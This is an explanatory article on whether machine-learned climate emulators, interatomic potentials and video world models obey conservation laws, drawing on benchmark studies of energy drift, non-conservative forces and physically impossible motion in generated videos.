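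They found a clearer conservation problem in the winds. Averaged over years, the northward and southward flows of air across each line of latitude must nearly balance, or air would pile up on one side. In cBottle and ACE2, these flows did not balance at some latitudes, which implies that air was passing through the ground. ACE2 holds the global mass of dry air constant, but its predicted winds can still be inconsistent with the local mass of air. Part of the imbalance may come from the calculation, since both models represent the atmosphere with only eight levels or layers.

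NeuralGCM was closest to AM4. In its simulations, land warmed more than the ocean, and tropical air warmed most at high altitude, as physics-based models predict. Zhang and Merlis attribute this to NeuralGCM's equation solver, which enforces the relations between temperature and wind. But NeuralGCM was unstable in some of their experiments, so they had to choose different ocean temperatures and hardware to complete the runs.

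### Right trends for the wrong reasons

A model can reproduce past warming and still get its cause wrong. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compared the AIMIP simulations with ERA5 and physics-based models from 1981 to 2014, almost all within the training period. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 degrees over those years. The table gives the range of warming in the simulations, leaving out the highest and lowest 5 percent.

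| Simulations | Warming over land, 1981–2014 (K per 34 years) |
|---|---|
| Physics-based models | 0.63 to 1.06 |
| AIMIP models | −0.28 to 1.18 |
| AIMIP models without MD-1.5 | 0.26 to 1.24 |

The AIMIP range is more than three times as wide as the physics-based one. MD-1.5, which cooled slightly, accounts for part of the difference, but the range is still more than twice as wide without it. Both versions of NeuralGCM followed ERA5 closely, while ACE2.1-ERA5 barely warmed. The AI models' wind trends were spread about as widely as those of the physics-based models.

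Most of the AI models also simulated a cooling stratosphere, as was observed. The observed cooling came mainly from rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss, neither of which the models received as an input. But the oceans warmed over the same decades, so a network could learn to predict a colder stratosphere from a warmer ocean. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, in which a model attributes the effect of a missing input to one that changes along with it.

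When Zhang and Merlis warmed only the ocean, and did so uniformly, NeuralGCM's stratosphere cooled markedly, but AM4's hardly changed.

Baxter and colleagues tested the opposite mistake with ACE2-ERA5, an earlier version of ACE2.1-ERA5 that does take carbon dioxide as an input. They ran it 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with the level fixed at its average over the training years, using observed ocean temperatures in both sets. With carbon dioxide fixed, the simulated land no longer warmed, and the warming of the tropical atmosphere almost disappeared.

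In physics-based models, by contrast, land still warms by 0.60 degrees, compared with the usual 0.90, when only the ocean warms and external forcings stay at preindustrial levels. The comparison is not exact, because those simulations held aerosols and other gases fixed as well as carbon dioxide. Even so, much of the land warming that comes from the ocean in physics-based models clearly comes from carbon dioxide in ACE2-ERA5. A scientist who used ACE2-ERA5 to separate the two causes would get the wrong answer, even though it matches the observed trend.

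Not every trend depended on this shortcut. When carbon dioxide was held fixed, about the same fraction of the trend in a pattern of summer winds over Europe remained in ACE2-ERA5 as in the physics-based models.

The winds high above the equator provide a test that doesn't depend on separating two causes. They reverse direction roughly every 14 months, in a cycle the atmosphere generates internally. cBottle's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5's from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 in the test years after 2014. Because cBottle generates each snapshot independently, it can't carry the cycle forward from one to the next. Baxter and colleagues infer that during training it had memorised which winds went with which ocean temperatures.

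None of these tests checks a budget. A model that attributes warming to the wrong cause could still conserve air, water and energy.

### Record-breaking heat

Weather forecasts can also go beyond the training data, such as when a place has its hottest day on record. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, *Physics World*, June 2026) reported that physics-based models still did better than AI on such events. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from Zhang and Merlis, found that AI models underestimated how often temperature records would be broken and by how much. This is a loss of skill rather than a conservation failure, since a forecast can be several degrees too cool and still have closed budgets.

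This may not be a general weakness of AI models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier study mainly tested models trained on squared error. Such training smooths forecasts and so understates extremes, while the single physics-based forecasts used for comparison are not smoothed in this way. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles from two Google DeepMind models with ECMWF's conventional ensemble.

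In 2022, 39 to 45 percent of record temperatures over land exceeded every prediction in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI ensembles. A statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI ensembles still scored better overall on extreme heat. The study covers only one year and one kind of extreme. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also finds that GraphCast and FuXi give the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, after adjusting for how each model makes its predictions.

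### Where emulators respond correctly

In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) argues that emulators work well in the domain they were designed for but are mostly unreliable outside it. He says they depend on correlations learned from their training data continuing to hold, and that many that pass tests on familiar data fail to conserve energy when something disturbs the climate. He concludes that "none of these emulators are real climate models yet".

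Schmidt gives the example of a weather emulator that has learned that tomorrow usually resembles today. If the ocean suddenly warms, the emulated atmosphere may stay too cold. ACE2-SOM made the opposite error and warmed too fast. Both errors can come from learned correlations, so a user can't predict the direction of an emulator's error just from knowing that it relies on them.

Some of his objections are too broad. He writes that emulators have no climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide, but ACE2-SOM accurately reproduced the settled climate at a carbon dioxide level absent from its training data. He also says they can't be used for tests on past climates such as the last ice age. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) reports that an ocean emulator adjusted appropriately to the Earth's orbit of about 6,000 years ago, which was not in its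 training data. This was an easier test than an ice age because conditions in that period were otherwise within the range of the training data, which is partly why the period was chosen.

*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) found that the emulators ACE2 and NeuralGCM came closer than physics-based models to the observed warming high above the tropics. Neither emulator captured the increase in extreme heat in the US Southwest, which the physics-based models did. ACE2's success in the tropics is also less convincing after the later test with fixed carbon dioxide, which showed that its warming there depended on the wrong input.

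Rainfall is the most consistent success in the tests with a uniformly warmer ocean. In all three AI models that Zhang and Merlis examined, global rainfall increased about as much as in AM4. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced the expected pattern in which wet regions become wetter and dry ones drier. ERA5 already contains many examples of the relevant physics, because warm air holds more vapour than cold air, and tropical rain increases sharply once a column of air holds about 50 mm of vapour.

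The agreement was partly luck, though, because two errors partly cancelled in the global average. Warming raises the amount of vapour at which heavy rain begins and makes rain heavier in the moistest air. The AI models tended to underestimate both effects.

In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) obtained a correct response to carbon dioxide from an emulator trained only on a present-day climate. Extra carbon dioxide slows the rate at which the atmosphere loses heat by radiation. Less condensation is needed to replace the lost heat, so rainfall decreases within about ten days, before the ocean has warmed much. The version of ACE they used had no carbon dioxide input, so at every step they added the gas's effect on air temperature, which a conventional radiation code calculated as about 0.1 degrees a day.

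They also had to change ACE's design. The standard version predicts rain at each place using data from the whole globe, and it responded incorrectly when they warmed the air everywhere at once. Ordinary weather warms some regions while it cools others, so the training data had no examples of uniform warming. In the modified version, rainfall depends only on the column of air above a place and the columns immediately around it. Trained on the same data, this version matched the physics-based model's global changes in rainfall and evaporation. The simulations lasted a month and kept ocean temperatures at present-day values, so they didn't test the years of gradual warming that ACE2-SOM got wrong.

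## What goes wrong in molecular simulations that do not conserve energy?

Simulated water can heat up without a source of energy, as the atmosphere did in ACE2-SOM. For water, researchers understand the cause well. Some learned models of atoms predict forces that do not derive from any energy function, so nothing keeps the total energy constant. One such model warmed liquid water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), even though its force error was small.

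### Why forces must come from one energy function

In molecular dynamics, a computer moves each atom according to the force on it, in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a simulated nanosecond takes about a million steps. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, gives accurate forces, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A learned interatomic potential is a neural network that approximates DFT's results much faster. It supplies only the energies and forces, and a conventional equation solver moves the atoms.

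The potential energy V of an isolated group of atoms depends on their positions, and the force on each atom is the negative gradient of V. The total energy E is V plus the kinetic energy, and it changes at the rate

dE/dt = Σ v · (F + ∇V)

where v is an atom's velocity, F is the force on it, and the sum runs over all atoms. If F = −∇V, the total stays constant, even if V is a poor approximation of the true energy. Physicists call such forces conservative. If the forces are not the gradient of any function, atoms can travel around a loop, return to where they started and have more energy than before.

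Even a small force that does not conserve energy can heat a simulated system. Suppose a particle circles on a spring while an extra sideways force, 0.4 percent as strong as the spring's, always pushes it counterclockwise. If the particle moves counterclockwise, its energy grows by about 2.5 percent per circuit and doubles after 28 circuits. A particle moving clockwise loses energy at the same rate, but it can lose only the energy it started with, while the counterclockwise particle's gain has no limit. A mixture of both therefore heats up on average.

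To conserve energy, a simulation needs a single energy function for the whole system. In *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials*, Immel, Drautz and Sutmann (2025) combined an accurate potential for the important atoms with a less compute-intensive one for the rest. Each potential conserves energy alone, but blending their forces atom by atom conserved neither energy nor momentum. Blending the energies and then taking the gradient conserved both, because the gradient includes a term for the changes in the blending weights.

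### Why some models predict forces directly

A network that predicts V can also supply the forces by automatic differentiation, which works backward through the network from the energy to the atoms' positions. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) estimate that this multiplies the computation by two to three in a simulation and by three in training. Direct models skip this step and output the forces directly. Examples include ORB-v2 and EquiformerV2, two general-purpose potentials that cover much of the periodic table.

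Direct models are sometimes more accurate too. A gradient model must fit energies and forces with one function, whereas a direct model can fit them separately. *MatRIS* (2026) reports that EquiformerV2, a direct model, had a force error of 63 meV/Å on a set of alloys, compared with 96 for the paper's own gradient model. (An meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and an Å is a tenth of a nanometre.) But on a set of drug molecules, EquiformerV2's error was 807, compared with 40 for the gradient model. Separate fitting can also help if the reference energies and forces disagree slightly, as they can in DFT calculations for metals.

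Predicting forces directly has the disadvantage of a shorter range. In a gradient model, the force on an atom depends on how moving that atom changes its neighbours' energies, which also depend on their own neighbours. The force therefore reflects atoms about twice as far away as in a direct model. When Bigi and colleagues added a third network layer to extend the range of both kinds of model, the direct model's force error fell from 32.8 to 24.3 meV/Å, while the gradient model's fell only from 20.8 to 18.6.

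### Tests for non-conservative forces

The most direct test uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each force component changes when each atomic coordinate changes:

J_ij = ∂F_i/∂r_j

For gradient forces, each entry is a second derivative of −V. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so J must be symmetric. Bigi and colleagues measure the asymmetry as

λ = ‖J − Jᵀ‖ / (2‖J‖)

where Jᵀ is the transpose and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. λ is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. In the spring example it is 0.004.

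Another test adds up the work that the forces do around a closed path. The total should be zero. Bigi and colleagues rotated and deformed one molecule in liquid water and then returned it to its starting position, keeping the other molecules fixed throughout. The result depends on the path, so a small value for one loop doesn't show that a model conserves energy.

The most practical test is to simulate an isolated system and track its temperature, which measures the atoms' average kinetic energy. The temperature should fluctuate around a constant value. A steady rise is a drift like those in weather models, and it shows the combined effect of violations of energy conservation along a realistic trajectory.

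A check that takes less computation compares a model's forces with the slope of its own predicted energy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) demonstrates this on two artificial models of a pair of atoms, which have identical forces but different energies. The model whose forces matched its energy scored 1.00, and the other scored 0.43. Because their forces are identical, both models would move the atoms in the same way. A low score therefore shows that a model's forces and energy disagree, but not necessarily that a simulation will heat up.

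### What happened to liquid water

Bigi and colleagues trained gradient and direct versions of the PET network on DFT calculations for liquid water. They also tested ORB-v2, which was trained on a broad range of materials.

| | PET, gradient | PET, direct | ORB-v2, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force error (meV/Å) | 19.4 | 24.8 | not comparable |
| Energy error (meV per atom) | 0.55 | 1.42 | not comparable |
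| Asymmetry λ | 0 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Work around one loop (meV) | 0 | 132 | 15 |
| Heating when isolated (degrees per picosecond) | none | about 7 | about 70 |
| Time per step for 192 atoms (milliseconds) | 19.4 | 8.6 | 11.9 |

The direct PET model's force error was small compared with the forces inside a water molecule, which are around 4,000 meV/Å. Yet the model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), fast enough that water at room temperature would reach 100°C in about ten picoseconds. ORB-v2 heated the water about ten times faster.

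ORB-v2 was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on this water dataset. But simulations of graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium also gained energy with both ORB-v2 and EquiformerV2, while two general-purpose gradient models kept temperatures stable.

The loop test would have ranked the two direct models in the wrong order, because ORB-v2's forces did much less work around the chosen path than PET's, even though ORB-v2 heated the water faster. The asymmetry λ ranked them correctly.

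The direct PET model's larger force error doesn't explain the heating. Bigi and colleagues also tested a gradient version of SOAP-BPNN, an older kind of network. Its force error was 41.4 meV/Å, well above the direct PET model's, but the temperature in its simulation did not drift.

The average force error doesn't reveal the problem, partly because it doesn't show whether the errors cancel around a loop. Simulations with the direct PET model gain only about 0.9 meV of kinetic energy per atom per picosecond, but this heating accumulates over thousands of steps. The force error also mostly reflects fast vibrations, since at a given temperature the mean squared force in a vibration grows with the square of its frequency. Relative to the interaction itself, the asymmetry is small between close neighbours but very large between distant atoms. It therefore most affects slow, collective movements,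 which researchers often want to study.

### How thermostats hide the heating

Most simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to keep the temperature near a target. The thermostat can remove the excess heat, but the average temperature may then look right while other properties are wrong.

A local thermostat applies friction and random forces to each atom separately. A global one rescales all the velocities together and disturbs the motion less. The table shows temperatures from the water simulations, which had a target of 300 K. A shorter response time means the thermostat acts faster and controls the temperature more strongly.

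| Model | Thermostat and response time | Average (K) | Hydrogen (K) | Oxygen (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-v2, direct | Local, 1,000 fs | 351 | 360 | 333 |
| ORB-v2, direct | Local, 10 fs | 300 | 301 | 300 |
| ORB-v2, direct | Global, 10 fs | 301 | 336 | 230 |
| PET, direct | Local, 1,000 fs | 313 | 311 | 316 |
| PET, direct | Global, 10 fs | 300 | 296 | 310 |
| PET, gradient | Global, 10 fs | 300 | 300 | 301 |

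In equilibrium, hydrogen and oxygen atoms should have the same average kinetic energy. With the global thermostat, ORB-v2 kept the average temperature almost exactly right, but its hydrogen was more than 100 degrees hotter than its oxygen. The forces kept adding energy to one element and removing it from the other, and a thermostat that controls only the total kinetic energy cannot correct this. Rescaling the velocities to hold the total energy constant, without a thermostat, caused the same kind of imbalance in another direct model.

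A strong local thermostat fixes the temperatures of both elements, but its friction slows the molecules. With a response time of 10 femtoseconds, diffusion in the PET simulations was about five times too slow. A researcher would need a run roughly five times as long to sample the same range of arrangements, which more than cancels the direct model's speed advantage. At 100 femtoseconds, diffusion was only about 1.5 times too slow, so the direct model might still save some time, but the water was 1.4 degrees too warm.

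Bigi and colleagues also tried a more selective thermostat, which controls fast vibrations strongly and barely affects slow movements. Other researchers had used it successfully against errors from the time step. With direct forces it failed badly, and the average temperature reached 524 K for PET and 1,182 K for ORB-v2. Direct forces are least conservative in the slow movements, which this thermostat barely damps.

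### Combining direct and gradient forces

Training a network to keep its Jacobian symmetric is possible in principle, but computing the full Jacobian for N atoms takes up to 3N evaluations, or up to 576 for a box of 64 water molecules. Bigi and colleagues therefore tested two remedies that need less computation.

They first trained a network to predict forces directly, then fine-tuned it to produce accurate forces from its energy gradient. This took about a third of the time needed to train a gradient model from scratch, and the result was as accurate. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, used the same method on a database of crystals and cut training time by 40 percent. The finished model computes its forces from the energy gradient, so it still conserves energy.

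The second remedy speeds up the simulation itself. A single network learns to produce both kinds of force. The solver uses the cheap direct forces at every step, and every eighth step it also computes the gradient forces. It then changes each atom's momentum by

8Δt × (F_gradient − F_direct)

in two halves, one at each end of the eight-step block. If the difference between the forces changes little over eight steps, this cancels the error that the direct forces would have caused.

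In the water simulations, the temperature no longer drifted, and with a global thermostat hydrogen and oxygen both stayed within 0.1 degrees of the target. The corrected simulation took about 1.2 times as long as one with direct forces alone, while using gradient forces at every step took 1.9 times as long. The same approach worked at constant pressure, where direct predictions of the stress had made the simulated box expand rapidly without a thermostat.

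Longer intervals between corrections save more time, but the difference between the two sets of forces can change too much within an interval. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops a similar scheme with stabilising measures that include making hydrogen atoms heavier, applying more friction to them, and rewinding the simulation when the two sets of forces disagree. These measures can alter the motion, so the mixed scheme still needs checking against a simulation that uses gradient forces throughout.

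### When direct forces may be good enough

The strongest argument for direct forces is that they become closer to conservative as models improve. The true forces are conservative, so a perfectly accurate direct model would be too. Bigi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect larger datasets and better networks to reduce some of the problems. In their tests, the direct version of SOAP-BPNN had a force error of 112 meV/Å and a λ of 0.032, eight times that of the direct PET model. With a weak local thermostat, water simulated with SOAP-BPNN reached more than a million degrees, compared with 313 K for PET.

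*ADAPT* (2025) defends direct models by citing evidence that high accuracy can keep drift small enough for some simulations. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) argues instead that direct forces restrict simulations to times too short for realistic use, and offers a way to speed up simulations while conserving energy. The water results favour the second view for long simulations. To keep temperature drift below one degree over a nanosecond-long simulation of an isolated system, the direct PET model's heating would have to fall by a factor of about 7,000.

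Finding a stable structure, a task called relaxation, is less demanding because errors have less time to accumulate. A program moves the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish. Non-conservative forces can still, in principle, drive the atoms around a loop forever. On liquid water, the direct PET model met a strict stopping criterion in 52 percent of attempts and the gradient version in 58 percent. ORB-v2 met it in only 9 percent, compared with 83 and 88 percent for two general-purpose gradient models.

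Direct models did very well in a benchmark with a looser convergence criterion. Loew, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons*, relaxed about 10,000 crystals with seven general-purpose potentials. The two direct models, ORB and eqV2-M (a version of EquiformerV2), predicted the crystals' volumes with about a third of the next best model's error. They failed to converge more often than the other models, but in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

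### Does energy conservation predict success on other properties?

The same two models were by far the worst at predicting phonons, the collective vibrations of atoms in a crystal. Phonons determine how much heat a material stores and whether its structure is stable. To calculate them, researchers move an atom a tiny distance, often 0.01 Å, and measure how the forces change.

In most of the crystals, the highest vibration frequency corresponds to a temperature of 500 to 2,000 K. The average error in this frequency was 17 to 98 K for the five gradient models, 291 K for ORB and 780 K for eqV2-M. The gradient models wrongly classified 5 to 23 percent of the stable crystals as unstable, compared with 85 percent for ORB and 93 percent for eqV2-M.

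Loew and colleagues attribute eqV2-M's frequency error to its non-conservative forces, but roughness in the predicted forces is probably part of the cause. If the force error changes by 1 meV/Å while an atom moves 0.01 Å, the calculated stiffness is wrong by 100 meV/Å². If the atom moves 0.2 Å, the same change makes the stiffness wrong by only 5 meV/Å². When Fu and colleagues used the larger displacement, eqV2-M's frequency error fell from 780 K to 50 K.

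This improvement was partly misleading, because a smaller direct version of EquiformerV2 gave fairly accurate heat capacity and other averages but still got the detailed vibration patterns wrong. Fu and colleagues also tested a direct version of their own network, eSEN, designed to vary smoothly. Its design did not guarantee energy conservation either, but it predicted the vibrations better than EquiformerV2 did.

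Fu and colleagues propose energy conservation in an actual simulation as a test for both problems. It is stricter than checking that a model uses gradients, because a solver with finite steps also needs a smooth energy function. For a simulation of length T with time step Δt, the energy drift is at most

CΔt² + C_N Δt^N T

where N is the number of well-behaved derivatives of the energy function, and C and C_N are constants. The first term is a fluctuation that does not grow with time. The second grows with the length of the simulation, and it stays small only if the energy function is smooth enough.

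One study trained versions of the neural network eSEN that differed in one design choice, then ran 81 simulations of metals, each lasting 100 picoseconds. The version that predicted forces directly had a force error of 43.6 meV/Å, and the version that calculated them from the gradient of a predicted energy had an error of 44.0, but only the second conserved energy. Another gradient version, with an error of 44.1, did not conserve energy. It considered only the 30 nearest atoms, so its energy could jump when one atom replaced another on the list. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) confirms this cause in a different network, where replacing the abrupt neighbour list with a smooth one stopped the energy drift.

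Among the models that passed the test, those with lower energy errors also predicted phonons and thermal conductivity better, but the energy error was a much less reliable guide to these properties among models that failed. Energy error is therefore more informative when a model conserves energy, though conserving energy doesn't guarantee good predictions. The evidence is correlational and covers a modest number of models, and some versions of eSEN that failed the test still predicted several phonon properties well.

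### What leading models do in 2026

Most leading general-purpose potentials now take their forces from the energy gradient. *DPA4* (2026) lists 22 models trained on the same crystal database and tested on Matbench Discovery, a widely used benchmark for finding new materials, and 20 of them use gradients. The other two, which predict forces directly, scored about 1.7 for thermal conductivity, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, while the best gradient model scored 0.23. But CHGNet, a gradient model that had failed Fu and colleagues' conservation test, also scored 1.7, which again suggests that using gradients is not enough.

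Unlike earlier Equiformer models, *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) is designed to have a smooth energy function and conserve energy in simulations. It still uses direct forces for the first stage of training, as do eSEN and Meta's UMA. DPA4 trains on gradient forces from the start, which its developers made practical with software that runs three times faster. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026), a later version, DPA-4.1, was among the highest-scoring of 62 models on Matbench Discovery on 15 November 2026, along with EquiformerV3 and TACE.

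Lysogorskiy and colleagues say that whether to use direct forces depends on the application, and that direct forces may be sufficient for some relaxations.

The benchmark's scoring partly explains why gradient models dominate it. Thermal conductivity counts for 40 percent of the combined score, which puts direct models at a large disadvantage. Among the 22 models listed, the direct version of EquiformerV2 came nineteenth overall but seventh at identifying stable crystals, ahead of 14 of the 20 gradient models. The benchmark also covers only crystals, so a high score doesn't show that a model can simulate liquid water without heating it.

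## Do video-generating world models obey conservation laws?

Conservation laws are harder to test in video models than in molecular models, because video models produce only pictures, not forces and energies that researchers can check. Researchers must first work out from the pixels how fast things move. The results so far are poor. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models available in September 2026. In the generated videos, balls that started from rest rolled over 43 of 49 barriers higher than their starting point, which takes more energy than the balls had.

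### How a video generator becomes a simulator

A video generator takes a starting picture, usually with a text prompt, and produces the frames that might follow. OpenAI titled its 2024 technical report on the Sora generator "Video Generation Models as World Simulators". According to *A Survey* (2025), such models have since drawn wide attention for modelling the physical world realistically.

In robotics, a world model is a learned model of how the surroundings respond to actions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes how a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, can practise inside one. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again. Developers can also use a world model to test a policy before trying it on a real robot, or to generate events that are too rare and dangerous to film in large numbers,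 such as car crashes. Some models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, respond to a user's actions while generating the video. Most of the models tested below instead produce a whole clip from one picture and a prompt.

Developers have mostly judged video models by appearance. One common score, the Fréchet Video Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and others rate sharpness or smoothness. Like RMSE, these scores can miss physical errors that affect only a small part of the frame. A ball 60 pixels across covers about 0.3 percent of a 1280 × 720 frame, so misplacing it changes at most 0.6 percent of the picture. The ball can therefore fall far too slowly in a video that otherwise looks perfect.

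### Measuring energy from pixels

Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, developed a benchmark called Morpheus from about 130 filmed experiments with falling balls, pendulums, collisions and the like. A segmentation program marks the object's pixels in each frame, and their centre gives its position. Differences in position between frames give the velocity. For a falling ball, the energy per kilogram is then

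E/m = ½(v_x² + v_y²) + gy

where y is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by the mass removes a number that no video reveals. In a real fall the sum stays constant. If a ball falls from height h with a smaller acceleration a, it lands with a kinetic energy of ah per kilogram instead of gh, so a fraction 1 − a/g of its energy has disappeared.

A video doesn't show how many metres a pixel covers or how much time passes between frames. So slow-motion footage of a real fall seems to show weak gravity, even though the fall obeys the laws of physics. Researchers can get the distance scale from an object of known size, but the best tests are those in which the units cancel.

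Tracking errors also grow as the calculation proceeds. If a tracker misplaces an object by a random distance σ in each frame, and frames are a time Δt apart, the typical errors are

speed: σ/(√2 Δt)

acceleration: √6 σ/Δt²

At 24 frames per second, a tracking error of one centimetre causes errors of 0.17 m/s in speed and 14 m/s² in acceleration, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity. Researchers therefore smooth the track or fit a curve to the whole motion.

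This works well with one object and a fixed camera. In Morpheus, real recordings scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for keeping conserved quantities constant, and adding artificial noise to the tracks changed the total scores by at most 3 percent. Li and colleagues' tracker measured the direction of a bouncing ball to within about 3 or 4 degrees in noisy test clips.

Car crashes are much harder to measure, because the camera moves and the vehicles hide each other. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on crashes from a conventional driving simulator. Momentum changed by 8 percent in the simulator's records, but by 27 percent in the motion reconstructed from video. The records showed no gain in kinetic energy, while the reconstruction showed an average gain of 21 percent. The reconstructed speeds were wrong by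 about 4 m/s for cars travelling at only 7 to 14 m/s.

### Balls that climb too high

Li and colleagues' barrier test doesn't require knowing a video's physical scale or playback speed, because a ball that starts from rest cannot rise above its starting height at any scale or speed. They gave each model a picture of a ball on a track with a hump ahead, and a prompt that said only that the ball moves along the track under gravity. In videos from six of the nine models, the ball crossed every barrier that was too high for it to cross physically, while in a conventional simulation it crossed none of them. In a related test with an upward ramp, the ball rose above its starting height in 63 of 72 usable clips, and the average peak for each model was between 1.15 and 2.36 times that height.

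The prompt may have encouraged the models to keep the ball moving, but its speed on ordinary slopes was wrong too. On a wavy track, a real ball is fastest at the bottom of each valley, where it has fallen furthest. In eight of the models, it was fastest somewhat earlier, closer to the steepest part of the descent. Li and colleagues describe this behaviour with the equation

dv/dt = −g_eff h′ − b(v − v_c)

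where h′ is the slope of the track, g_eff is gravity adjusted for rolling, v_c is a cruising speed, and b sets how quickly the ball returns to that speed. If b is zero, energy is conserved. If b is large, the speed depends only on the slope at that moment, and the effect of earlier descents soon disappears. With b at 5 per second and a cruising speed of 1 m/s, a ball on a 20-degree climb slows to about 0.6 m/s and then continues uphill at that speed forever. Variants of this equation fitted all nine models better than real physics in slow motion did, although four still showed clear discrepancies.

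This is probably because video diffusion models generate all the frames of a clip together. A weather model computes each state from the previous one, but joint generation doesn't require the ball's speed or energy to carry over from one frame to the next. When Li and colleagues added a small bump or dip to the track, three models changed the ball's path by 4 to 11 mm before the ball reached the bump or dip.

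Collisions were no more consistent. In reality, a single rule for a given material determines how a ball bounces off a plate. Li and colleagues fitted such a rule to each model's bounces, in case the model had consistently simulated an unusual material. Even with the best fit, the ball's direction was typically off by 15 to 74 degrees.

### Wrong accelerations and lost momentum

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with motion-capture recordings of real objects. The table shows the closest result any model achieved in each test.

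| Test | Real value | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of a falling ball (m/s²) | 9.81 | 1.84 (Seedance 2.0) |
| Acceleration of a wooden block on a slope (m/s²) | 2.58 | 2.06 (Cosmos 3 Nano) |
| Acceleration of a metal block on a slope (m/s²) | 2.67 | 0.43 (Genie 3) |
| Period of a pendulum (s) | 1.06 | 1.83 (Wan 2.7) |
| Share of momentum passed on in a Newton's cradle | 0.93 | 0.76 (Wan 2.2) |

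Some motions had the right form but the wrong values. Genie 3's pendulum matched a regular swing almost perfectly, but its period of 1.90 seconds implies a gravity of about 3.1 m/s², about a third of Earth's. Slow motion can't explain all of Genie 3's errors, because it would reduce every apparent acceleration by the same factor, and the model's falling ball showed no downward acceleration at all.

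Conventional physics engines also make errors. With their default settings, Isaac Sim passed on only 20 percent as much momentum as the real cradle did and Newton 26 percent, both less than the best video model, and Genesis produced no usable result. But Isaac Sim and Newton got the pendulum's period right to within about 10 percent, and all three engines kept its energy within about 4 percent of the starting value.

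Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, found average accelerations of 1.5 to 2.3 m/s² for falling balls in six earlier models. A ball falling at 1.8 m/s² lands with less than a fifth of the energy it should have. To rule out slow motion as the explanation, they dropped two balls in the same clip from heights h₁ and h₂. The times t₁ and t₂ that the balls take to land should satisfy

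t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

whatever the strength of gravity, the size of a pixel or the frame rate. All five models in this test departed from the rule. In Google's Veo 3, the higher ball took on average 6.7 frames longer than the lower one to fall the same distance.

The accelerations depend on the length of the clip. Li and colleagues varied the length in four models. In three of them, events took longer almost in proportion to the clip's length, so gravity in the same scene appeared about six or seven times stronger in a three-second clip than in an eight-second one. In clips from MiniMax-H3, the ball always reached the end of the track about nine-tenths of the way through the clip. Accelerations from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

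### Momentum in generated car crashes

Chen and colleagues tested eight models on car crashes with a benchmark called CrashTwin. They measured the change in total momentum p during an impact, relative to the motion beforehand:

J_p = |p_after − p_before| / Σ m|v_before|

The best model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2-14B, scored 0.68, and the worst, SkyReel-1.3B, scored 0.96. Reference crashes scored 0.31 with the same reconstruction method, so measurement error doesn't fully explain the models' higher scores. In one clip from Veo 3.1, two vehicles almost stopped on impact and then sped up again.

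However, a clip in which the cars never touch automatically scores 1, so the averages combine missing crashes with faulty ones. A model that left out 54 percent of the crashes and matched the reference on the rest would also score 0.68. SkyReel's scores for momentum, angular momentum and energy all correspond to 93 or 94 percent of crashes missing, which suggests that they mostly reflect collisions that never happened. The formula can also give a perfect score of zero to an impossible crash, because two cars that pass through each other unchanged keep all their momentum.

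### Have newer and larger models closed the gap?

In 2024, Kang and colleagues trained video models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional motions and collisions, then tested them inside and outside the range of the training data. Wang and colleagues cite tests like these as evidence that the physical laws such models learn generalise poorly, much as some climate emulators fail in unfamiliar climates.

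*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which gives a model the start of a filmed experiment and scores how closely its continuation matches what really happened. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports Physics-IQ scores of 28 to 46 out of 100 for versions of Cosmos and Alibaba's Wan with extra training to improve their physics.

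A video can score low on Physics-IQ without breaking a conservation law. Tragoudaras and colleagues applied its measures to pairs of real recordings of thrown objects, and the paths overlapped by only 0.01 out of 1. The comparison was harsh, because the throws started differently and Physics-IQ allows for variation between real recordings. But it still shows that two videos can obey the same laws and look very different.

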